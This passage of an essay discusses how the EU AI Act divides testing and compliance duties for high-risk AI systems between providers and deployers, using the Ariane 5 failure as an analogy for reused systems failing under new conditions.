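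Article 25 also covers companies that substantially modify a high-risk system or put their own name on it. It does not cover a new use if the system is not high-risk before or after the change. If a law firm starts filing summaries that it used to read only for background, the system's failure rate could rise sixfold, as in the invented example of court judgments, without making it high-risk. On Ariane 5, the navigation unit had the same purpose as before, measuring a rocket's attitude and movement, but on a different trajectory.

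The grace period for older systems has a similar weakness. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. This spares companies from reassessing products already on the market. But a new customer may use the same product in very different conditions, and the software reused on Ariane 5 failed under new conditions even though its design hadn't changed.

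### Who should have to check

One reason to place the burden on providers is that they have the full test results, know how they trained the model, and can search for failures too rare for any one deployer to find. Central testing also saves effort. If 1,000 deployers each need 3,000 tests of the same demand class, the provider can run 3,000 tests once, rather than the deployers running three million between them. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives model providers "a particular role and responsibility" because many other systems depend on their models.

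Deployers know things that a provider cannot easily find out, including who uses the system, what harm a mistake would do and who checks the answers. They also decide whether to put the system into service. A provider that had to guarantee every use might forbid all the difficult ones, and hospitals or small companies that could have used the model safely would lose access to it. But a small company may not be able to test a model thoroughly. If it has to meet all of a provider's duties, it may give up a useful application or ignore the rules. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much for high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus allowed more time without solving this.

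The EU has divided responsibility for one kind of misuse between providers and deployers. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the amending regulation, a provider breaks this rule if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system to produce such images.

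The same principle would give providers some responsibility for common uses that they have not advertised. Anthropic's usage data show that people ask Claude medical questions, especially at weekends, so a provider could reasonably be expected to foresee this use. It could test its model on such questions, publish the results and add safeguards, but it could not be expected to know that one clinic has started using the model for patients whom a nurse used to assess.

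The fairest way to divide this work is by who has the information. Providers should publish their results by demand class, with the test conditions and known failures, and deployers should describe their use and test whatever the provider's results do not cover. If either side objects that these details are commercially sensitive, a provider can still disclose failure counts without revealing how it built the model, and a deployer can use them without telling the provider about its customers.

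Someone still has to compare the stated conditions with the new use. On Ariane 5, nobody compared the trajectory with the unit's limits. For a model, the deployer should do this, because it knows how it will use the model and can refuse to start. The provider has to make the comparison possible. If the broker sees that only 50 of the provider's 10,000 tests covered a class of work that makes up 30% of its demands, it can ask for more tests of that class before any customer relies on an answer.
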